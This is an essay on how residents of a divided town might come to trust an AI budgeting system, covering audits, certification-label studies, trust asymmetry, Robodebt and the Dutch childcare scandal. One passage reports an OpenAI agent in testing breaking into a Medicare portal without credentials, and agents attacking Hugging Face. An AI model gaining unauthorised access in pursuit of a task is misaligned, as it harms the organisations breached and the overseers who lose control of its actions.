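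Comparing systems can't reveal a slant they all share. Residents also have to trust the officials who choose the systems and enter the bids. If those officials could pick the result they liked best, comparing systems would make favouritism easier. Jacobs and Pieters mention that when voting machines keep both an electronic and a paper record, someone has to decide beforehand which record counts if they differ. The town would likewise have to decide in advance which system made the award and what would happen when the others disagreed.

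### Public participation in writing the rules

Residents who distrust a developer's values could ask to write the rules themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. In such a process, people can see where the rules came from and which ones divided participants, and the developer can't simply present its own preferences as the public's.

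Even when the public writes the rules, the organisers choose the participants and combine overlapping proposals, and the developer trains the system on the result. If residents voted that the system should "treat both camps fairly", they could not tell whether it had learned to do so. A vote that price should count for 60% of a decision is much easier to enforce, because the number goes into a calculation that anyone can repeat. Public participation is therefore most useful as a check when the rules are precise, though the camps may find vague rules easier to agree on.

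Some people would give users a role in checking systems too. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) asked interviewees who should certify AI, and one answered "quite democratically, the users". Users can report problems that a laboratory would miss, such as a system that misreads handwritten applications. But they would be unlikely to notice that a firm's quality score was five points too high.

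### Appeal to a human

An appeal doesn't require anyone to understand the system. The person affected says what is wrong with the decision, and a human with the power to change it reviews the case. People seem to want this protection, since participants in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment trusted the government much less when its decisions were hard to challenge.

Appeals work best against mistakes that the affected person can recognise. A taxpayer can tell that the system has recorded one child when she has two. A firm that loses a bid can't tell whether the winner's quality score was too high unless it can see the winning bid and the reasons for the score. Favouritism that harms each resident only slightly may never lead to an appeal. If the council published how often reviewers changed a decision, residents could at least see whether the reviews had any effect, though a low rate could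 mean either that the system was good or that the reviewers deferred to it.

In a divided town, an appeal also brings back the original problem, because one camp may distrust the human reviewer. She would have less power than a councillor who wrote the budget, since she could only reconsider challenged decisions and would have to give reasons. But if both camps could agree that a reviewer was fair, they might ask why she shouldn't divide the money herself.

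People value control over a decision, but not above everything else. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 841 people chose whether a human or an algorithm would make an investing or dating decision. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. The human and the algorithm each offered an expected profit of either 3% or 21%, and each either left the final decision to the participant or transferred the money automatically.

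The average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Across the three experiments, control and better outcomes both influenced the choice, and how much each mattered depended on the context. Some residents might therefore give up some control for a much better budget. But an investor with the final say can protect her own money, whereas the town can't give every resident a veto over a shared budget. An appeal gives each resident less control than a veto, since it only offers a second look after the decision.

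### Whether certificates make people trust a system

Most residents will never read an audit report, but they might see a certificate or seal that summarises one. Several experiments have tested whether such labels make people trust an AI system more. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people chosen to match census figures and found that labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations.

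de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, reached a similar conclusion in three studies. A simple label increased trust, and a label that listed the principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect. The label worked mainly by making people think the system competent and reliable, and less by creating an emotional bond. The first study had only 128 participants, whom the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages, and whose average age was 28, so its results may not hold for a whole town.

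People who saw a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. A label could therefore harm a small supplier that could not afford certification, even if its system was just as good. Labels would also give whoever issues them considerable power over which systems a council could justify buying.

Other researchers found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not affect trust, but increased it among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood those seals least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and reports one possible explanation, a "trust tipping point", in which a label helps when people doubt a system but adds nothing once they consider it trustworthy.

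The effect may also fade as people gain experience. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company's summary of an academic study with the same title, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those who had been told it was certified rated their trust in it at 3.53 on average, against 3.19 for the others, and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most.

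When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, so they trusted it less. A certificate could therefore reduce the town's trust in the system if the first budget contained an obvious mistake. But certification also made participants more likely to follow the unreliable system's advice when it was correct.

Participants in that experiment could find out how reliable the system was by using it, but residents could not find out how fair a budget was that way. The certificate's early effect might last much longer in the town, whether or not the system deserved it. A seal in an experiment raises trust because participants believe it, so a dishonest seal that looked the same would presumably raise trust just as much. These results are evidence that certificates can persuade people, but not that they help people tell good systems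 from bad ones.

### Who checks the auditors

If a seal persuades mainly those who trust its issuer, the town has to decide whether to trust the auditor instead of whether to trust the developer. An auditor may want the developer to hire her again, or may have helped design what she is testing, as TNO had. The council could appoint someone to check the auditor, but residents could then ask who checks that person, and so on.

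One reply is that residents need several auditors who are unlikely to hide the same thing, even if residents don't all trust any one of them. If the hill and the centre each appointed an auditor, and both reported that the system treated the camps evenly, a resident of the hill could believe the result without trusting the centre's auditor, because her own camp's auditor had good reason to object to any bias against the hill and did not.

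Designers of voting systems use similar reasoning. Jacobs and Pieters recommend dividing responsibilities among organisations so that things can go wrong only if all of them collude. They also describe mix-nets, in which several authorities in turn shuffle the encrypted votes. If even one authority is honest, nobody can link a vote to a voter by its position.

The benefit of a second auditor depends on how independent the two are. Suppose two auditors find the same fault, and each has a 10% chance of covering it up. If those chances are independent, both will cover it up only 1% of the time. But if the developer pays both auditors, and whatever persuades one would also persuade the other, the figure could stay close to 10%. Even honest auditors could both miss a fault if they use the same test.

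The auditors' interests also have to conflict over the bias being checked for. The hill's and the centre's auditors would each look for favouritism towards the other camp. Neither would have much reason to ask whether the developer owned shares in the firm behind bid B, because a bias towards that firm would harm both camps about equally. The firm behind bid A would have a strong reason to ask. Giving losing bidders access to the system would therefore provide a better check on the town's contracts than adding another auditor from each camp.

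Auditors with opposed interests may also disagree when nothing is wrong. An expert hired by the losing firm will probably find something to criticise in any system, and residents who can't judge the criticism may believe their own side. The dispute is easier to settle if it concerns something both experts can reproduce, such as a hash that doesn't match or a score that changes with the firm's name. More auditors would not settle a question of judgement, such as whether durability deserves so much emphasis.

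The group that ended electronic voting in the Netherlands, We Do Not Trust Voting Computers, had no official role and took no money from the manufacturer. It demonstrated its findings on television, so nobody had to take its word for them. It could do this because it had obtained the machines. If the town's system ran on the developer's servers, a losing bidder could not test it this way unless the council had written a right of access into the contract before buying.

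## How public trust in a technology forms and erodes

Few residents will ever test the town's AI system or read an audit of it, so they will judge it in other ways. In studies of public trust in nuclear power, food additives and other technologies that people can't inspect, four things seem to matter: people's own experience, the word of intermediaries they already trust, a sense that those in charge share their values, and visible accountability.

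In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) tested experience and shared values together. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the annual risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and riding a motorbike, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser was typically off by about 5% and the other by about 20%. For the first 16 activities, students saw the true figure afterwards, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate. They got no feedback on the next 16, and they gave more weight to the adviser that had been more accurate.

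Students also trusted an adviser more if a short profile showed that the adviser agreed with them on questions such as whether money matters more than most things. Agreement raised trust whether or not the adviser was the accurate one, even though opinions about money have no bearing on how dangerous scuba diving is. In a survey of students in Zürich, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, similarly found that shared values were associated with trust in the people behind pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweeteners, and that students who trusted them saw larger benefits and smaller risks. In a town whose two camps want different things, a developer that seemed to share the hill's priorities could therefore gain trust on the hill and lose it in the centre.

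Most people encounter a large technical system through somebody who represents it. A patient who knows nothing about drug trials, for example, may trust a medicine because she trusts her doctor. The sociologist Anthony Giddens called such encounters "access points", and *The Dynamics of Impersonal Trust and Distrust in Surveillance Systems* applied the idea to interviews with 31 Londoners.

The intermediary can be a friend or relative instead of an expert. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes two postal surveys, one about the risks of mobile phones and one about the risks of building on former industrial land. Respondents had high trust in scientists, doctors, friends and family, and low trust in businesses and national government. They trusted friends and family even though those in the mobile phone survey thought they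 knew more about the risks than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that people had answered the easier question of whether they trust their friends in general. A neighbour's story about the budget system might therefore influence people more than the auditor's report.

Accountability can raise trust for good or bad reasons. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate is full of talk about trust but has little to do with trustworthiness. She argued that audits are not worth having if they encourage people to trust the untrustworthy. In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research* (2004), O'Neill also asked whether transparency rules only make organisations disclose information without really communicating. For example, if a council put 10,000 pages of system logs online, most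 residents would know no more than before.

### Slovic's asymmetry principle

The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is "typically created rather slowly, but it can be destroyed in an instant". He called this the asymmetry principle.

Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant. Some suggested good management, such as careful record keeping, and others suggested poor management. For each item, students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. Slovic reported only how many students chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White later averaged all the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good news raised it by 3.07.

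Falsified records, a cover-up and a lie to the government were among the items that damaged trust most, whereas a serious accident that the plant had brought under control did comparatively little damage. Among the good news, students responded better to a local board with the authority to close the plant than to an on-site government inspector, public access to records or tours for visitors. By analogy, residents might respond better to a committee that could switch off the budget system than to one that could only read reports about it.

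Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry.

- Bad events are easier to notice. An accident has a date and a place, but nobody can say how many good events a plant produces by running safely for a day.
- People give bad events more weight once they notice them.
- People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news.
- Distrust feeds on itself, because distrustful people avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret new events in line with what they already believe.

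He saw public distrust as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by social and technological change, rather than a result of ignorance or irrationality. In the town, the opposition, the press and the camp that got less money would all have reason to look for the system's mistakes, and a working democracy gives them the means to publicise what they find.

The evidence for the principle is weaker than its fame suggests. The students predicted how they would react to one invented story at a time, and people are often bad at predicting their own reactions. Nobody measured how the effects of several stories add up, so the averages also don't imply that three good stories would cancel two bad ones.

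### When good news counts as much as bad

Many of Slovic's students probably disliked nuclear power already, so bad news about a plant was not only negative but also consistent with what they believed. To separate the two effects, Eiser and White described the same six good and six bad events as happening in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect on trust in the nuclear industry, but good news had the larger effect on trust in the pharmaceutical industry. Studies of food additives found the same pattern. Bad news about colourants had more influence than good news only among people who already disliked them, while good news about vitamins tended to have more influence than bad news.

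Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the same ambiguity in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. Bad news had more impact than good news, but British opinion already leaned against such food, so the difference could be due either to the news being bad or to people's prior beliefs. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that people who distrusted the nuclear or food industry still trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Prior trust can therefore protect an organisation from a scandal, and prior distrust can prevent it from getting any credit for doing well.

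The kind of news matters too. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, expected the asymmetry to be weaker for general policies than for single events. They sorted Slovic's items into these two kinds, then ran a smaller study designed to test the difference. The table gives the average change in trust, ignoring direction. The two studies used different scales, so figures are comparable only within each study.

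| News | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items, single events | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Slovic's items, policies | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Later study, single events | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Later study, policies | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In the later study, a good policy raised trust as much as a bad policy lowered it. A policy covers many future decisions, so it gives people more evidence than one decision does. The town's developer would probably gain little trust by advertising a single fair budget, and more by accepting a rule that no update takes effect without a public test.

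A real disaster, the 1986 Chernobyl accident, also did less damage to support for nuclear power than the principle might suggest. Eiser and two colleagues had happened to survey people living about 16 km from a British nuclear plant shortly before the accident, and they contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well.

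One attempt to reconcile these findings separates trust in people who share one's values from confidence in their performance. According to the review *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception*, supporters of this view hold that trust is resilient but confidence is fragile, because one failure to meet an objective standard can destroy it. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes more cautiously that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. He adds that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes.

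People's initial attitudes toward AI are probably closer to their attitudes toward nuclear power than toward vitamins. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 US adults to read about advances in either AI or other science, in linguistics, medicine and dating. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. If prior attitudes determine how much bad news reduces trust, a failure of the town's system would reduce trust in it more than a success would increase it. But the study did not compare the effects of good and bad news, and no participant read about a government.

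### Robodebt

Two governments have tested public trust much more harshly by using automated systems against people on benefits. From 2016, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated check, known as Robodebt, that compared the income welfare recipients had reported with the income in their tax records. A large difference could mean that someone had claimed too much.

The method was flawed because benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If a recipient didn't supply payslips, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights. That is correct only for someone with a steady wage, and many people who need benefits work irregularly.

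Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight only while she is out of work. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
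| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due under averaging | Not claimed | A$50 |

Averaging implies that she received A$450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, a total debt of A$5,850. She owes nothing. To prove it, she has to find payslips that may be several years old. People could challenge Robodebt's decisions, but they had to disprove the debt themselves, with evidence that officials had once requested from employers.

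In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$750 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

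A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It also found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of income averaging as early as 2014.

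The commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name and referred some individuals for possible legal action, although the scheme's nickname suggests that a robot was to blame. The system divided a number by 26, as the department wanted, and officials could have understood all of it. It was not AI in the sense of learning from data. The commission still recommended that governments tell people when a machine makes a decision, give them a clear way to have it reviewed, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts.

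Researchers cannot easily tell whether trust recovered. The 433,000 people make up only about 2% of Australian adults, so even if all of them lost trust in government, the national figure would fall by no more than about two points, unless other Australians reacted too. Elections are also a poor measure. Voters re-elected the governing coalition in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running, and removed it in 2022, when they had many other reasons to. To find out, researchers would have to follow the people who received the debts. They got their money back, but many of them still depend for their income on the agency that wrongly accused them.

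### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. An algorithm helped choose whom to investigate, but officials, judges and a severe law caused most of the harm. The tax authority demanded a whole year's benefit back for small mistakes. Parents who had to pay €2,000 of their childcare costs themselves, but could prove they had paid only €1,500, could lose their entire benefit of, say, €10,000. For years the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some lost custody of their children.

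From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of error, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model used nationality as a risk factor, and how staff were not told why an application had scored high. The country's data protection authority had already found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

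This model only informed officials, so it had less power than the Australian system, which could produce a debt unless the recipient proved it wrong. Yet once the score drew an official's attention to a family, that family faced a demand for the full amount. A council that wants to limit a system's power by having it only flag suspicious cases should therefore also look at what happens to the people it flags.

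A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the childcare benefits scandal had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and a second inquiry in 2024 criticised the government, parliament and the courts. Neither inquiry put the main blame on the algorithm, although its discriminatory scores made the injustice worse and harder for parents to discover. The inquiries did not measure public opinion, however, and a parent who reads that her nationality raised her risk score may distrust both the officials and their software.

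Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before an election in which his party again won the most seats. Dutch trust in national politics then fell sharply, but the country was also going through the pandemic and months of failed coalition talks, so it is unclear how much of the fall the scandal caused. The government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses. These delays could also reduce trust, since the state was again asking families to prove what had happened to them.

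In both countries, outside pressure took years to expose the failure. The victims depended on lawyers, journalists and persistent politicians because the agencies defended their decisions for as long as they could. The agencies' conduct resembles the cover-up that so damaged trust among Slovic's students more than it resembles the accident under control.

### Late disclosure of the Medicare breach

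In 2026, another organisation's failure affected Services Australia, the agency that handles welfare payments and runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a portal that the agency, formerly the Department of Human Services, uses to publish Medicare statistics.

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute, then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that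 the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The complaint was mostly about the delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company told no one in Australia until 10 September, another 29 days later, when it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The message sat unread for about a day and a half. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, also objected to how OpenAI reported the incident.

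Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing those affected, but he accepted that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). A developer that waits for certainty avoids false alarms, but those affected can't protect themselves in the meantime. Eiser and White argue that people notice which kind of mistake an expert has made, and that a false alarm can even increase trust. An unnecessary warning might have damaged trust in OpenAI much less than its silence did.

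The government was slow as well. Documents it later released to parliament show that the news took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, and that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. Albanese told the public later in September. Residents would face the same two delays in learning of a fault in the town's system, because the developer would have to tell the council and the council would have to tell them.

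Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI looked for misconduct by its own agents, found some, and reported it voluntarily, though late. A less careful company would have found nothing to disclose, and its reputation would be better for it. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents, while Anthropic said it had found no case involving Australian government websites. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that reports few incidents has safer agents or has searched less thoroughly.

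Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A legal deadline would reduce the disadvantage honest developers face when they disclose them, but it would still depend on developers noticing what their agents had done.

### How opinion on AI has moved

Americans had grown more negative about AI before the Medicare breach became public. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on an annual survey with Bentley University, reports that the share who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Only 9% think it does more good than harm. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% after rising gradually for two years.

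Views changed most among adults aged 18 to 29. The share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, and the share who trust businesses' use of it fell from 30% to 20%. Their expectations about work may be part of the reason, since the share who think AI will reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75%. AI's mistakes don't seem to be the cause, since Americans as a whole have become less likely since 2023 to say that AI is worse than people at driving, financial advice or medical advice. More capable AI can even lower trust if people fear what companies will do with it.

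Rutgers surveys found that the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% to 30% between late 2024 and August 2026. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46% overall, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Donald Trump returned to the presidency between the two surveys, so people may have been judging AI partly by who was promoting it, as the research on shared values would predict.

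Gallup found that Republicans trusted businesses' use of AI more than other groups did, but that their trust fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026. The Gallup and Rutgers results can both be right, because Gallup asked about businesses and Rutgers asked about AI itself. Republican confidence may also have risen steeply after the election and then slipped. Majorities of both parties still told Rutgers that they want strict regulation of AI.

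The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a much shorter period. It surveyed about 1,300 US adults in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 of them took part both times. The share who expect AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years fell from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance, but opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

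Residents can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, whatever they think of AI. But the jump may also reflect a general unease that people act on once somebody proposes a building on a particular site. Residents with no strong opinion of AI could similarly turn against the town's system when it affects their own road.

Annenberg interviewed the same people twice, so it could also measure how stable individual answers were. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64. Many people had therefore changed their answers, in both directions, even though the average hardly changed. If a council held votes on the system in March and July, it might get the same total from somewhat different supporters.

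The timing mostly rules out the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, as an explanation for these trends. According to OpenAI's report on the July attack against Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the company identified its agents on 20 July as the likely attackers.

| Date in 2026 | Fieldwork or disclosure |
|---|---|
| 17 February to 20 March | First Annenberg survey |
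| 16 June to 19 July | Second Annenberg survey |
| 5 July to 1 August | Latest Rutgers survey |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| September | The Australian government announces the Medicare breach |

The second Annenberg survey ended the day before OpenAI made the connection, so the incident can't explain the opposition to data centres. Some Rutgers respondents answered before the news and some after, and the published results don't separate the two groups. Gallup's article gives no fieldwork dates. None of the dated surveys took place after the Medicare announcement, and no published poll has compared opinion before and after it. Rutgers measured the rise in anger against a 2024 survey, so other events in the almost two years that followed, including lay-offs and higher electricity prices, could have caused it.

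To measure how an incident affects opinion, researchers need to survey the same people shortly before and after it, as Eiser and his colleagues happened to do for Chernobyl. Annenberg could do the same with its panel by repeating its questions. If AI follows the pattern of nuclear power, opinion will have shifted modestly against it, mostly among people who already had doubts.

### Using AI without trusting it

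The share of Americans who have used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while confidence in AI stayed flat. Rutgers found that about half of Americans, and 48% of daily users, are worried about AI. Using AI doesn't seem to have reassured people much, although personal experience is supposed to be one of the main ways people come to trust a technology.

Some of them have little choice, as 31% of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI. Like the customers of Baier's shop, they may be relying on something they don't trust. Others may find a tool useful for letters and recipes but still worry about what AI will do to employment or elections, and using the tool more won't settle those worries.

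People's stated trust can also lag behind their behaviour. Twyman and colleagues measured students' trust in two advisers through both the students' estimates and their own ratings, on a scale where 0.5 means equal trust in the two advisers and 1 means trust only in the better one. When the government agency was the better adviser, students' estimates implied a score of 0.61, but their ratings gave 0.57. When the consumer organisation was better, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Students had learned to rely on the better adviser slightly more than they reported, perhaps without realising it. Similarly, some of the Americans who express no more confidence in AI than before may be relying on it more.

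People may rely on a technology without knowing much about it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, they answered 49% correctly on average, compared with 48% for all respondents.

Use and attitude appear more closely linked in Annenberg's figures. Of those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of those who had not used it at all. Using AI might make people more positive, or people who dislike it might avoid it. In the four months between the two surveys, the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Rutgers asked whether people had ever used a major tool, and that number can hardly go down, because it still includes people who tried a chatbot once, disliked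 it and stopped.

A council could make the same mistake with its own figures. If residents had to apply for parking permits through the AI system, the council could soon report that most of them had used it, but the total would include everyone who had first tried to reach a human.
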